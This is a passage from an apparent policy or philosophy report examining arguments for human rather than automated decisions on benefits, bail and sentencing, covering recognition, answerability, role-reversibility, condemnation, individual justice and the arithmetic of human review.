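The argument applies better to decisions about bail than to decisions about benefits, because the farm worker's eligibility depends on what he has earned, not on what he will choose to do. The software still bases his score on patterns in other people's claims, but whether it is unfair to generalise from them is a separate question.

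### A life sentence, a parking fine and a refusal of benefits

Susienka's argument clearly covers a life sentence, where the stakes are very high and the judge has duties to the defendant. It doesn't cover an ordinary parking fine, because the stakes are low and the driver has no special relationship with whoever issues the ticket. Shany likewise excludes trivial dealings with algorithms, such as film recommendations, from the right he describes.

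Benefits decisions are a harder case. Susienka expects the protected decisions to be those about liberty, health and relationships, and would settle the exact boundary by public debate. One of her examples is a refusal to cover life-saving treatment, which can be an administrative decision much like the caseworker's. But the caseworker, unlike a doctor who has treated the farm worker for years, may never have met him. The relationship that matters is probably the one between him and the state he depends on, which the caseworker represents.

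The stakes also vary between claimants. The same refusal might mean that one family misses a holiday and another loses its home, and the agency cannot always tell which from the form. The agency could let software award benefits but require a person to make every refusal, since few claimants who receive what they are entitled to would complain that no person had considered their case. Officials could then spend their time on the people who most need recognition. However, nobody would catch the software's mistakes in claimants' favour.

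Even where a decision calls for recognition, other considerations may matter more. Heyns would not give up dignity in war to save lives, but Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, as long as people are clear about what they are giving up.

A nominal review would not give the farm worker recognition. Schultz calls a human decision-maker "merely performative" if the algorithm's output is the only justification for the decision. Heyns says that a power to override a weapon must be real, and it is not real if everything happens too fast for anyone to use it. Susienka doubts that reviewers would often use even a real power, because they are under pressure to agree with the software. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that they may become "moral crumple zones", people whose main role is to absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

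A serious review could provide recognition even if the reviewer never overrode the software, as long as she understood what the refusal meant for the farm worker and made the judgement her own. To find out whether its caseworkers review cases this way, the agency could check how long they spend on each refusal, how many they make in a day and whether they can explain one without mentioning the score.

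## Answerability and judgment by an equal

When the farm worker telephones the agency about its refusal, he might want any of three things. An *explanation* would give him the reasons. *Accountability* would mean that somebody faces a penalty if the refusal was wrong, such as a reprimand for the caseworker or a compensation bill for the agency. *Answerability* would mean that somebody must justify the refusal to him, listen if he disputes the justification, and then defend the refusal or change it.

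He could get one of these without the others. The agency might pay him compensation without ever explaining what went wrong, or it might publish its scoring formula even though no official would discuss his case.

### What a machine could supply

He could learn a great deal from software with a good explanation tool. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the Oxford legal philosopher John Tasioulas describes what a proper explanation of a court's decision would involve. The explanation must exist, not be a trade secret, and be one that ordinary people can follow. It must also give the reasons that actually led to the decision, and those reasons must justify it.

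Many systems that predict well would fail the last two conditions. The program Lex Machina apparently forecasts the outcomes of American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do. It relies on facts such as the judge's name, the law firms involved and the value of the claim, none of which is a reason why anyone deserves to lose. A second program could write a respectable legal opinion for each forecast. The American law professor Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge whose opinions persuaded experts, even if the reasons it gave did not produce its rulings. Tasioulas thinks such reasons may be "fool's gold", meaning that they only look like a justification for the ruling.

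Benefits software that only applied fixed rules could meet all these conditions, for example by showing that a claimant's savings exceeded the legal limit. The software that refused the farm worker could not. An accurate explanation would show that his score was high because his earnings fluctuate, but it wouldn't justify the refusal, since fluctuating earnings don't make anyone ineligible. It would still help him by showing him what to challenge. A caseworker who refused him on a hunch and thought of better reasons afterwards might tell him less.

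Some accountability is also possible when software makes the decision. Nobody can punish software, but its records may show who set the threshold for refusals, and a court can make the agency pay. This requires a person or organisation able to bear a penalty, but nobody has to review the farm worker's file.

A program could provide some of what people want from answerability. It could read the payslips the applicant uploads, reply to his arguments and reverse the refusal. But the agency, not the program, would have the duty to justify the refusal. Unless an official had considered his case, the agency's staff could tell him that the software is usually right, but not that this refusal was right.

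### Tasioulas's case for a human decision

Tasioulas begins with the rule of law, which requires officials to apply the rules they have announced. Software seems well suited to serve this value because it would treat identical cases identically. Human judges often apply the rules erratically. In one study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

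Tasioulas then argues that it matters that officials follow the announced rules because people can weigh reasons, including legal ones, and decide for themselves how to act. Officials who ignore the rules show no respect for that ability. If so, the way officials reach a decision matters as well as the decision itself. He illustrates this with a passage from Plato's *Laws*, in which slave doctors treat other slaves by trial and error, without explaining the illness or listening to the patient. The doctors of free citizens explain the illness, learn from the patient and prescribe nothing without consent. Both methods might cure the disease, but the second also lets the patient take part in the treatment.

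His argument about answerability can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's ability to act on reasons.
2. A legal decision fully respects that ability only if whoever makes it can commit to the law, take responsibility for the decision and answer for it to the person affected.
3. Software cannot do this.
4. So even a correct legal decision by software lacks part of what makes the rule of law valuable.

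Tasioulas supports the second premise by pointing out that people who lose in court, and are sure the judge was wrong, can still value having had a judge who considered the law and took responsibility for the ruling. He also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even though they know a human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm. Volokh rejects the premise because he thinks a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable only as means to sound and fair results.

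The losing party's attitude does not prove Volokh wrong. People may value judges who take responsibility because such judges tend to be careful, and someone who loses one case may need a careful judge in another. The equal-results test rules out that explanation, and on Tasioulas's view the losing party would still have a complaint. Many people will agree with him about prison sentences but be less sure about parking permits.

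Huq points out that every automated decision already involves people, so one might reply that these people can answer for the software they chose. Tasioulas accepts this but calls their answerability "diffuse". They answer for adopting the system to the whole group of people it affects, whereas a judge answers to one defendant for one sentence.

But a person can become answerable to an individual after the first decision. In the equal-results test, claimants from both offices can appeal to the same tribunal. If its members are people, they answer to the farm worker for their ruling on his case, even if software made the original decision. An official who studied his file after the software refused him, and told him she stood by the refusal, would also be answerable to him.

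Tasioulas has described the resulting right in two ways. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he says it is primarily a right to have a person decide instead of an AI, not a right to appeal against an AI's decision. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) would forbid AI to make some decisions, and let people opt out of others or appeal to a human. Their examples of decisions that might qualify include hiring, prison sentences, loans, welfare benefits, university admissions and priority for medical treatment. They leave the right's scope to democratic debate and expect it to vary between cultures. The argument from answerability better supports this looser version, since an appeal can provide an answerable person.

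### Reciprocity, solidarity and the jury

Tasioulas also values *reciprocity*, by which he means that citizens and officials reason about the same law and each recognise that the other is doing so. A citizen works out what the law requires before acting, and a judge works out whether the citizen complied. At a trial they do this in each other's presence, and the judge's reasons can show the defendant that the judge took the defence's arguments seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he contrasts sentencing with cancer diagnosis, where patients may want only an accurate diagnosis and be largely indifferent to whether a doctor or a machine makes it.

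These arguments assume that AI cannot commit itself to a law or a decision. Tasioulas first presented them in a 2021 lecture. He and Ober consider what would follow if a future AI were conscious and could direct its own reasoning. They think its judgments would still lack *solidarity* because it would not share the human condition. A judge who is lenient with someone who suffered an abusive childhood may think "there but for the grace of God go I". An AI could pass the same sentence, but in their view it would not mean the same thing. Susienka's argument about recognition also appeals to shared vulnerability, and has the same difficulty with judges who feel none.

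Tasioulas replies to complaints about real judges by saying that human judgment at least makes answerability and reciprocity possible, which gives people something to hope for. That hope is reasonable in a court that hears both sides, but much less so in an office that spends eight seconds on each claim. He also concedes that reciprocity may lose all its value if decisions systematically depart from the law or the law is grossly unjust.

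He supports the general idea that processes matter beyond their results with two good examples. People want trial by jury even if a panel of experts would reach better verdicts, and they want to govern themselves even if a benevolent dictator would make better laws. But people value voting mainly because they take part themselves, and the farm worker takes no part in the caseworker's decision unless the caseworker asks him something. The jury example is closer to his case, because jurors are ordinary citizens judging one of their own. But the caseworker is a paid official applying the agency's rules, so her judgment does not automatically have the value of a jury's.

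Tasioulas calls answerability and reciprocity intrinsically valuable. In this report's terms, his argument gives human judgment constitutive value because it is part of treating people as reasoning citizens under law. Explanations and appeals are also useful as means because they help people find mistakes.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, tie the value of the jury more closely to equality by arguing that people should be judged by someone who could have been in their place, an ideal they call *role-reversibility*. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and might one day be the defendant. The juror can therefore appreciate how serious a conviction is for the defendant, and can regard it as "a constraint we have decided to impose on ourselves" (quoted in Sparks and Jayaram,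 2022, *Rule by Automation*). A machine that can never be a defendant cannot judge on these terms, however accurate it is, and so they conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it has robot defendants.

Few judges are likely to trade places with the people they sentence. Sparks and Jayaram point out that judges and administrators often keep their posts for years and decide about people much less fortunate than themselves. If a real chance of trading places were necessary, much of what human officials do would fail this requirement too. The caseworker would come closer to meeting it than most judges, since she could easily lose her job and claim benefits.

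Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only that role reversal be possible, but Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. They imagine a society that picks a few children at random to be its rulers for life. Any citizen might have been chosen, yet it would be odd to call the rulers' decisions democratic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that role-reversibility comes in degrees and that this society has very little. On that view, few public institutions other than the jury would have much.

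Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility serves further ends that a society with machine judges might achieve in other ways. For instance, human rulers who are subject to their own laws have a reason not to make those laws too harsh. Software has no privileged position to protect, but the legislators and managers who commission it do, so the important condition may be that the software would also decide their claims.

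That suggests a democratic form of reciprocity. Elected representatives could choose the rules for the benefits software, publish them and apply the same system to everyone, including themselves. The farm worker could then see the refusal of his claim as the result of a constraint citizens had imposed on one another, although no person had judged him. Sparks and Jayaram think automation can serve freedom under similar conditions, provided people can contest its decisions and it uses only considerations everyone could accept. Software has no will for a claimant to depend on, as he can depend on the will of an official with discretion.

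Democratic authorship would provide much of what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value, but only if citizens' representatives decided what the system does. No legislature decided that seasonal earnings should count as suspicious; the software learned this from old claims. Whether public approval of a whole system can replace control over single decisions is a larger question, but general approval does not mean that anyone has considered the farm worker's payslips.

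Sparks and Jayaram describe a different, everyday role reversal. The official judges the claimant, but the claimant can also judge the official, who may feel the force of the claimant's resentment. They contrast this with a caste system, in which the upper castes can criticise the lower but not the other way round. It makes no sense to resent software, though people can complain about it. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure whether citizens need to be able to blame officials or whether complaining is enough, since "society, after all, isn't like a marriage".

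On their account, an official must have some discretion to be a proper target of blame. A clerk whose rules leave her no choice may hear complaints all day without deserving resentment. But discretion also gives the caseworker power over the farm worker's income, so an agency cannot make its officials fully answerable for their choices and also ensure that nobody depends on those choices.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Brennan-Marquez was more cautious in a February lecture, arguing that mercy will be much harder to automate than justice because legal rules cannot fully explain it (UConn Law, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Tasioulas notes that rules can contain some mercy, as when sentencing guidelines tell judges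 to be lenient with offenders who repent. Software could apply such a rule, but it might miss a reason for mercy that no rule mentions. Mercy has little place in an ordinary benefits claim, however, because the law already entitles an eligible claimant to the benefit.

Role-reversibility is instrumentally valuable when it discourages harsh laws or prompts officials to be careful. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson mainly claim that it also has constitutive value, because judgment by someone who could have been the defendant is part of self-government. They say this would hold even if machines produced better results by every measure. The argument is most convincing for juries and weakest for career officials, whose place no citizen expects to take.

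### Condemnation

According to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a prison sentence both takes away someone's freedom and condemns what they did, whereas a parking fine only costs money. Taylor (2023) argues in *Justice by Algorithm* that sentencing is one of the ways a community expresses this condemnation, and that software can make it meaningless.

Taylor compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs the facts and decides each sentence herself. Judge Joe always imposes the sentence recommended by a program called ProTRACTOR, which is as good at sentencing as Judy. When Judy gives one burglar two years and another four, the difference expresses her view that the second burglary was worse. Joe has no view about either burglary, so one can ask him why he relies on ProTRACTOR, but not why he thinks the second burglar deserves four years. Taylor says that such sentences are not *attributable*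 to Joe, meaning that they are not really his decisions, even if he deserves blame for relying on the program.

One remedy is to require judges to use the program only for advice and reach their own conclusions. Taylor doubts that this would work reliably, since judges may not understand the program or may trust it too much. Another remedy is to look for control among the people who design the system. If they build it to punish some crimes more severely than others, they may be condemning those crimes.

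It matters who designs a sentencing program. A victim who sees a court punish her attacker learns that her community takes her rights seriously, which she can't learn from a software company's opinions. Taylor therefore proposes a principle of *meaningful public control*, under which people who act for the political community must have meaningful control over sentencing decisions. They could be judges or members of a public agency that designs the program. A private company could help only if public bodies limited its discretion, for instance through detailed specifications. COMPAS is unlikely to satisfy this principle because its method is secret.

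It is doubtful that designers can condemn someone they know nothing about. Like legislators, they can decide in advance that violent burglaries deserve longer sentences than others, but they have not judged a particular burglar's motives or remorse. If the program learned its own weights from data, they may not know which facts affect its recommendations. Taylor acknowledges that machine learning makes it hard to hold designers responsible for each recommendation and suggests that explanation tools may be necessary. Tasioulas would say that even well-informed designers answer only for the system. The two therefore disagree about whether a sentence needs a human judge, though both think its accuracy is not all that matters.

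The argument is also limited to decisions that condemn. A lender who refuses a loan isn't accusing the applicant of wrongdoing, so the argument gives no reason to have a person score credit applications. The refusal of the farm worker's claim is probably similar if the agency says only that he is ineligible. If the agency accuses him of fraud, as Michigan accused claimants through MIDAS, Taylor's principle is much easier to apply, because a public finding that someone lied to the state should come from a person entitled to speak for the state.

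Even then, the state may not be entitled to condemn anyone. Taylor discusses Tommie Shelby's view that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes lacks the standing to condemn them. Taylor replies that keeping public officials in control may at least make such hypocrisy easier to see.

Human control is necessary here because only people can condemn on a community's behalf. It has constitutive value as part of condemnation, but the reasons for condemnation that Taylor takes from Feinberg mainly concern its effects, such as upholding the law and protecting victims' self-respect. Another way of achieving these effects would weaken the case for requiring a human to impose the sentence.

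### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be to blame for harm caused by a machine that learns. People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they control it and can foresee how it will behave. When a machine changes its behaviour through experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do and its operators unable to control it. It would then be unfair to blame either for the harm, and the machine cannot be blamed because it is not a moral agent.

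In the farm worker's case, the programmers never designed the software to treat seasonal earnings as suspect, and the caseworker did not know that it did. But calling this a gap may excuse the agency too easily, since it chose software that learns and could have tested it on seasonal workers first. Sparks and Jayaram think a designer's claim not to have foreseen a problem is sometimes justified and sometimes "a poor excuse".

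Even where nobody could have foreseen the harm, a law can make the agency compensate its victims without proof of fault. That closes the gap in accountability but not the gap in answerability, because a law can make someone pay even if they never considered the farm worker's case.

Putting a caseworker in the loop can turn her into one of the moral crumple zones that Yeung warned of. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term, took it from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that blaming the person nearest an accident can likewise protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a control-room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Public discussion of the accident focused on the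 operators' errors.

Suppose a newspaper reports that the farm worker was refused, and the agency disciplines the caseworker, who had eight seconds to decide and a score to go on. The agency can then claim to have held someone accountable. But the caseworker still cannot justify the refusal to him, and the software will treat the next seasonal worker the same way. Disciplining her may even delay a correction, because the agency can blame a fault in the system on one employee's carelessness.

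Responsibility is a genuine reason for human control if the agency gives the caseworker the time, information and authority to decide before expecting her to answer for her decisions. If the agency wants her signature mainly so that she takes the blame, responsibility is a pretext for nominal review. One test is whether the agency would still pay for her review if it could never discipline her for a refusal. An agency that wanted only someone to penalise could name its director, who has far more power over the software.

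A fair division of blame would hold each person responsible for what they could control. The caseworker would answer to the farm worker for whether she read his payslips properly. The manager who chose the software and knows its limits, as the tracing condition requires, would answer for how it treats seasonal earnings. If the purpose of holding them responsible is to deter carelessness or compensate victims, their control is valuable as a means, and the manager's control may be enough. The caseworker's control is necessary only if, as Tasioulas believes, the farm worker is owed an answer from someone who decided his case.

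## Deciding each case on its own merits

The software refused the farm worker's claim largely because some past claimants with fluctuating earnings had hidden income. Even if an official was accountable to him for the refusal, he could still complain that it was not based on the facts of his own case.

The ideal behind this complaint is *individual justice*, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits rather than generalise from other cases. An agency can fall short of this ideal even if it does well on accuracy, consistency and fairness between groups, which are easily confused with individual justice.

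Suppose the agency requires claimants to confirm their income every year within 28 days. One woman goes into hospital on the fifth day and comes out on the thirty-third. Three days later she hands in her form with a letter explaining the delay. The law excuses lateness for good cause, but the software has no field for hospital stays. It records only that the form arrived eight days late, and stops her payments.

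If 1,000 people a year hand in the form more than a week late, 900 without a good excuse and 100 with one, software that stops all their payments decides 90% of these cases correctly. It is also consistent, because it treats all the late forms the same way. If the 100 people with good excuses come equally from all groups, it does not disadvantage any group. But it ignores why her form was late, which is the most important fact in her case. As Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, accuracy is an average, so a rule can be highly accurate and still be wrong for a particular person.

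Computer scientists also have a measure called *individual fairness*, under which people who are similar in the respects that matter for a task should get similar results. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that this is closer to consistency than to individual justice. A model that meets the measure still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so in effect it sorts people into very small groups.

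Somebody also has to decide which people count as similar. Binns imagines two students with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language and may therefore be better qualified. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, says the maxim "treat like cases alike" is almost empty until someone specifies what makes cases alike. If only the date matters, the woman's form is like one from a claimant who forgot the deadline, but the two are very different if the reason matters too.

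Schauer adds that institutions often ignore relevant differences on purpose. A pass/fail course gives the same grade to a brilliant student and one who barely passed. Courts that follow precedent treat somewhat different cases as the same, which makes the law more stable and predictable. The agency's deadline has a similar purpose, which it would hardly serve if every claimant could reopen it.

### Bending the rule

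People were uneasy about general rules long before computers. In Plato's *Statesman*, a visitor from Elea admits that nobody could tailor a rule to each person. But according to a review of Schauer's book *Profiles, Probabilities and Stereotypes*, the visitor also says it would be a disgrace not to do so whenever possible.

Aristotle called this kind of correction *equity*. He thought that laws have to be general, but that human behaviour is too varied for general rules always to fit. When a law gives the wrong result in a case, an equitable judge decides as the lawmakers would have if they had foreseen it. Aristotle compared this to the strip of lead that builders on Lesbos used for measuring, which bent to the shape of the stone. Big Think has applied the same image to decisions by software.

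Tasioulas defends equity, though he treats it as separate from the rule of law. He notes that Kant, by contrast, called it "a mute divinity that must not be heard". He also reports a common fear, described by the British judge Lord Sales, that AI would apply the law rigidly even where this caused injustice.

American law requires individual consideration in death penalty cases. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), which Cen and Raghavan discuss, the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime.

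Aristotle was writing about rules that people had made and announced. The 28-day deadline is one of these, and its good-cause clause builds some equity into it. The software flags seasonal earnings as suspicious, but that is not a rule of this kind, so the farm worker needs an official to look at his payslips rather than bend the law.

### Binns's argument for human judgment

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. Much of the reasoning appears in his 2019 paper. A model trained on past cases gives a new person a result by comparing them with earlier people who had the same features. Adding features makes the comparison closer, but the result still depends on comparison. The model also accepts only a limited range of inputs, whereas the merits of a case may depend on a kind of fact nobody thought to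 ask about or a reason nobody has considered before. An official who reviews the model's output can consider additional information and mitigating circumstances.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes software that used fixed inputs to decide whether people with illnesses qualified for a state-paid caregiver. One input was whether the person had foot problems. An assessor visited one person and recorded none, because the person was an amputee. The assessor answered truthfully, so involving a human is not enough if all they can do is fill in the form.

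Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. The software counts how many days late the woman was, when the legal question is whether she had a good reason for being late.

Binns also considers how individual justice may conflict with consistency and non-discrimination. Caseworkers who weigh every circumstance afresh may reach different conclusions about the same facts, and this discretion leaves room for prejudice. He identifies another problem when people review only some of the decisions, because only some claimants then receive individual justice. For example, if the agency sends its caseworkers only the borderline scores, and eight days' lateness puts the woman well past the threshold, nobody will read her letter.

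### Human judgment generalises too

Schauer's best-known objection to individual justice is that people also judge by generalising. Even when officials seem to look directly at a case, they interpret it using past experience. A caseworker who reads the woman's discharge papers believes them because hospital papers are usually genuine, and excuses the delay because people who spend four weeks in hospital are usually in no state to deal with forms. The textbook chapter likewise says that all reasoning from past examples is insufficiently individualised. An insurer that charges a skilled driver more because she owns a red sports car could look at her driving record instead, but it would then be comparing her with other people with similar records.

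Officials made crude generalisations about people long before machine learning. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, reports that the first tool for predicting who would violate parole dates from 1927. One of its 21 factors was the nationality or race of the prisoner's father.

If individual justice forbids all generalisation, no caseworker can provide it, and Binns's argument gives no reason to prefer a caseworker to software. He needs a less demanding version of the ideal. The most plausible version requires decision-makers to be open to any fact that matters in the case, including facts nobody listed in advance, and to let those facts change the result. This fits his remarks about new kinds of information and reasoning. It also fits what the woman wants, since she isn't asking the caseworker to set aside all general knowledge of hospitals.

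Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, argues that deciding each case on its own merits does not distinguish people from machines either. Officials can rely on statistics, and software can use evidence about the individual. A program that checks hospital records uses more information about the woman than a caseworker who goes by the score and the date.

Huq also sees no general objection to using statistics for predictions. He asks why evidence about whole populations can justify laws on seatbelts and vaccination but not decisions about bail or parole. But a seatbelt law places a small burden on everyone, whereas a judge who refuses bail on that basis sends one person to jail because of how others behaved.

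He takes the objection more seriously when officials have to establish what someone did in the past. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner is out and, relying on those odds, believes the screen is blue. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen was not blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Only the friend's belief depended on the colour of the screen, much as tracking requires a system's behaviour to depend on the relevant facts.

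Huq accepts that this difference matters for deterrence, because people have less reason to obey the law if courts will punish them for what others do. But he thinks deterrence is the state's interest, so it cannot be the basis of an individual's complaint.

An example from Geddes suggests otherwise. Suppose that 99% of the people at a concert got in without buying a ticket, and the state relies on that statistic to prosecute a woman who did buy one. Her decision to pay made no difference to what happened to her. Geddes argues that this diminishes her autonomy, which is her own interest and not only the state's. Sabera similarly argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that making risk scores fairer and more accurate does not protect defendants' right to be treated as individuals.

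Even so, the concertgoer needs her ticket checked, and a barcode scanner can do that. Her complaint is about the evidence, and Huq is right that such a complaint gives her no claim to have a human weigh it.

### The same facts before different officials

Officials who do look at the individual case may disagree about it. The asylum judges whom Tasioulas discusses are an extreme example. He also describes how Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein classify such *noise*, or unwanted variation. A judge's decisions may vary with irrelevant events, such as a defeat for the judge's football team, some judges are harsher than others on average, and judges may differ in which cases they treat harshly. Casey and Niblett add that people who decide case by case may be swayed by hindsight or by their own ideas of what the law is for.

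Suppose the agency lets its caseworkers override the score, and two of them each handle 50 of the 100 late claimants with good excuses. One excuses 45. The other thinks sick people should ask a relative to hand in the form, and excuses only 20. Together they save 65 people's benefits, while the software would have saved none. But two women with identical discharge papers may now get opposite results.

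This is inconsistent, and it is also a failure of individual justice, because the result depends partly on which caseworker opens the envelope and not only on the merits of the woman's case. The agency could tell caseworkers to excuse anyone who spent more than a week in hospital. That would settle her case, but it is another general rule and would not help the next claimant, who missed the deadline because of a flood.

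Human decision-makers can also treat cases less individually than they appear to. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that simple decision trees using only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has missed a court date before. This finding makes it hard to assume that judges usually decide each case afresh. They may still do so occasionally, when they notice something unusual, because a model can miss those few cases and still be accurate overall.

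Cen and Raghavan see an advantage in human inconsistency. A popular hiring program may reject the same person at every company that uses it. Human employers make different mistakes, so one of them may offer the person a job. This helps the woman less, because there is only one benefits agency. She would have the same chance only if she could appeal to a second official.

### Software that reads the letter

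Binns and Huq wrote about software that relied on features chosen in advance. Today's language models can read the woman's letter and discharge papers along with the rest of her file. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) notes that many people thought AI's main weakness in applying rules was that it could not notice new but relevant features of a case. Its experiments with language models suggest that this may no longer be true.

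If the agency used such a model, the model could compare the dates of her hospital stay with the deadline, find that she returned the form three days after coming home, and excuse her. Nobody would have had to create a field for hospital stays. The model could do the same for the claimant in the flood. If it excused 90 of the 100 people with good excuses and made no more mistakes about the other 900 than the caseworkers did, it would serve individual justice better than they did.

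A model that reads the letter could still go wrong. Cen and Raghavan describe four ways in which people become exceptions to a model's rule. The model may lack a relevant fact, have seen too few similar people, be too simple to capture the real pattern, or have learned from conditions that no longer hold. The letter supplies a missing fact, but the model might still misjudge an unusual excuse. If the woman wrote no letter, a caseworker could telephone her and ask why she was late, though software could also send her a message.

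The agency could also lose the benefit of having the model read the letter. If the model only rated each excuse from one to ten and the agency passed that number to the old software, the letter would be reduced to one more field. The model might also favour people who write well. The agency could check by testing two edited copies of the letter. Changing the dates so that the woman had two free weeks before the deadline should change the decision. Keeping the original dates but rewriting the letter clumsily should have no effect.

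Researchers have begun to measure this kind of legal judgment. *JusticeAxis* (2026) places good decisions between rigid rule-following and ungrounded discretion, and scores decisions against three references written by lawyers. Agreement with lawyers is useful evidence of good judgment about ordinary excuses, but weaker evidence when an excuse is so unusual that lawyers would disagree about it, which is where individual justice matters most.

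Binns could correctly reply that a language model still generalises from what it learned in training, but Schauer's objection applies equally to the caseworker. He could also reply that the model treats the woman as a type, because anyone who sent the same file would get the same result. But claimants who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same result, so this is a fault only if the file leaves out something relevant.

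A better reply is that deciding a case on its merits takes more than responding to the right facts. Perhaps the decision-maker must also understand what it is like to be ill and worried about money, and take responsibility for accepting that as an excuse. A model could excuse the right people without doing either. This reply draws on Susienka's argument about recognition and Tasioulas's about answerability. If those arguments succeed, they already give the woman a claim to a human decision, so individual justice adds nothing to it, and it can't replace them if they fail.

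Individual justice therefore makes a human necessary only while machines miss relevant facts or fail to respond to them. Software that uses a fixed score does miss them, so an agency that relies on it has a strong reason to employ caseworkers who can depart from the score. For software that reads whole files, Cen and Raghavan's proposal is a better guide. They argue that a decision-maker must take care to rule out that someone is an exception before applying a rule to them, and must take more care when the decision could do more harm. Losing her benefits could seriously harm the woman, so the agency should ask why she was late before it stops her payments. It should also send a caseworker any type of excuse it has not tested the model on.

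## Whether human reviewers make decisions more accurate and more equal

A caseworker who reads a sick woman's hospital letter may save her benefits. The same caseworker may misread another file and overturn a correct decision. Whether reviewers reduce an agency's mistakes depends on how often each of these happens and on how many of the software's decisions were wrong before review.

### When review reduces mistakes

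Let *e* be the share of cases that the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of right decisions that they spoil by changing them. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the software decides 10,000 claims and gets 800 (8%) of them wrong. Reviewers correct 240 (30%) of the wrong decisions but also overturn 460 (5%) of the 9,200 right ones, so the number of mistakes rises from 800 to 1,020. This happens even though the reviewers seem to have good judgement, since they are six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

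This happens because there are 11.5 right decisions for every wrong one. Reviewers improve accuracy only if they are more than 11.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The more accurate the software is, the more discerning its reviewers must be. The table shows how the same reviewers would change 10,000 decisions by worse and better software.

| Software's error rate | Mistakes before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Mistakes after review | Ratio of *c* to *w* needed to break even |
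|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 8% | 800 | 240 | 460 | 1,020 | 11.5 |
| 2% | 200 | 60 | 490 | 630 | 49 |

Reviewers who improve a poor system's decisions can therefore make a good system's decisions worse, so an agency that upgrades its software should test its reviewers again.

If a decision has only two possible outcomes, such as award or refusal, the condition is simply that more than half of the reviewers' overrides must be right. In the example, only 240 of 700 are. An agency could estimate the share that are right by asking an expert to re-examine a sample of overrides, even if it did not know how often its software was wrong.

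Reviewers may do better if they see only the doubtful cases. Suppose 400 of the 800 mistakes are among the 1,000 claims with the software's lowest confidence scores. Reviewers with the same skill who saw only those claims would correct 120 wrong decisions and overturn 30 right ones, so the total number of mistakes would fall to 710.

Review also costs money. Under the rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), checking a program's answer is worth the cost only if the chance that the answer is right is below 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*, where *r* is the chance of an error after review, *k* is the cost of the review and *L* is the loss from a mistake. If reviewers leave 5% of answers wrong and a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, they should check only answers with less than a 94% chance of being right. The reviewers in the example leave 10.2%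 of decisions wrong, so having them check every claim would not be worthwhile even if review were free.

Some models of human review leave out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers always give the right answer, to study other features of the problem. On that assumption, more review always means fewer mistakes, and the only limit is the budget. An agency that planned its staffing this way could spend more on reviewers and get worse decisions.

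### Correcting some people's mistakes more than others'

Suppose the software wrongly refuses 100 eligible long-settled residents and 100 eligible recent migrants. Reviewers overturn 40 of the residents' refusals and 20 of the migrants'. Wrongful refusals fall from 200 to 140, but 60 residents and 80 migrants still go without their money. The review has made decisions more accurate and has also created a gap between two groups that the software wrongly refused in equal numbers.

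This can happen even if the reviewers aren't hostile to migrants, because they may find it easier to phone people who speak their language or to trust payslips from employers they have heard of. The migrants are still better off than they would be with software alone, so abolishing the review for the sake of equality would hurt them too. But the 80 who are still refused can fairly complain that the agency took more trouble over other people's cases. The agency could address that complaint by hiring interpreters, without helping fewer residents.

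Review can also remove a gap between groups. If the software had wrongly refused 80 residents and 140 migrants, and reviewers had reversed 20 of the residents' wrongful refusals and 80 of the migrants', each group would be left with 60. Testing the software for bias is therefore not enough to show whether the final decisions are equal. The agency also has to know how often reviewers correct wrong decisions and overturn right ones for each group.

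### Caseworkers and chatbots

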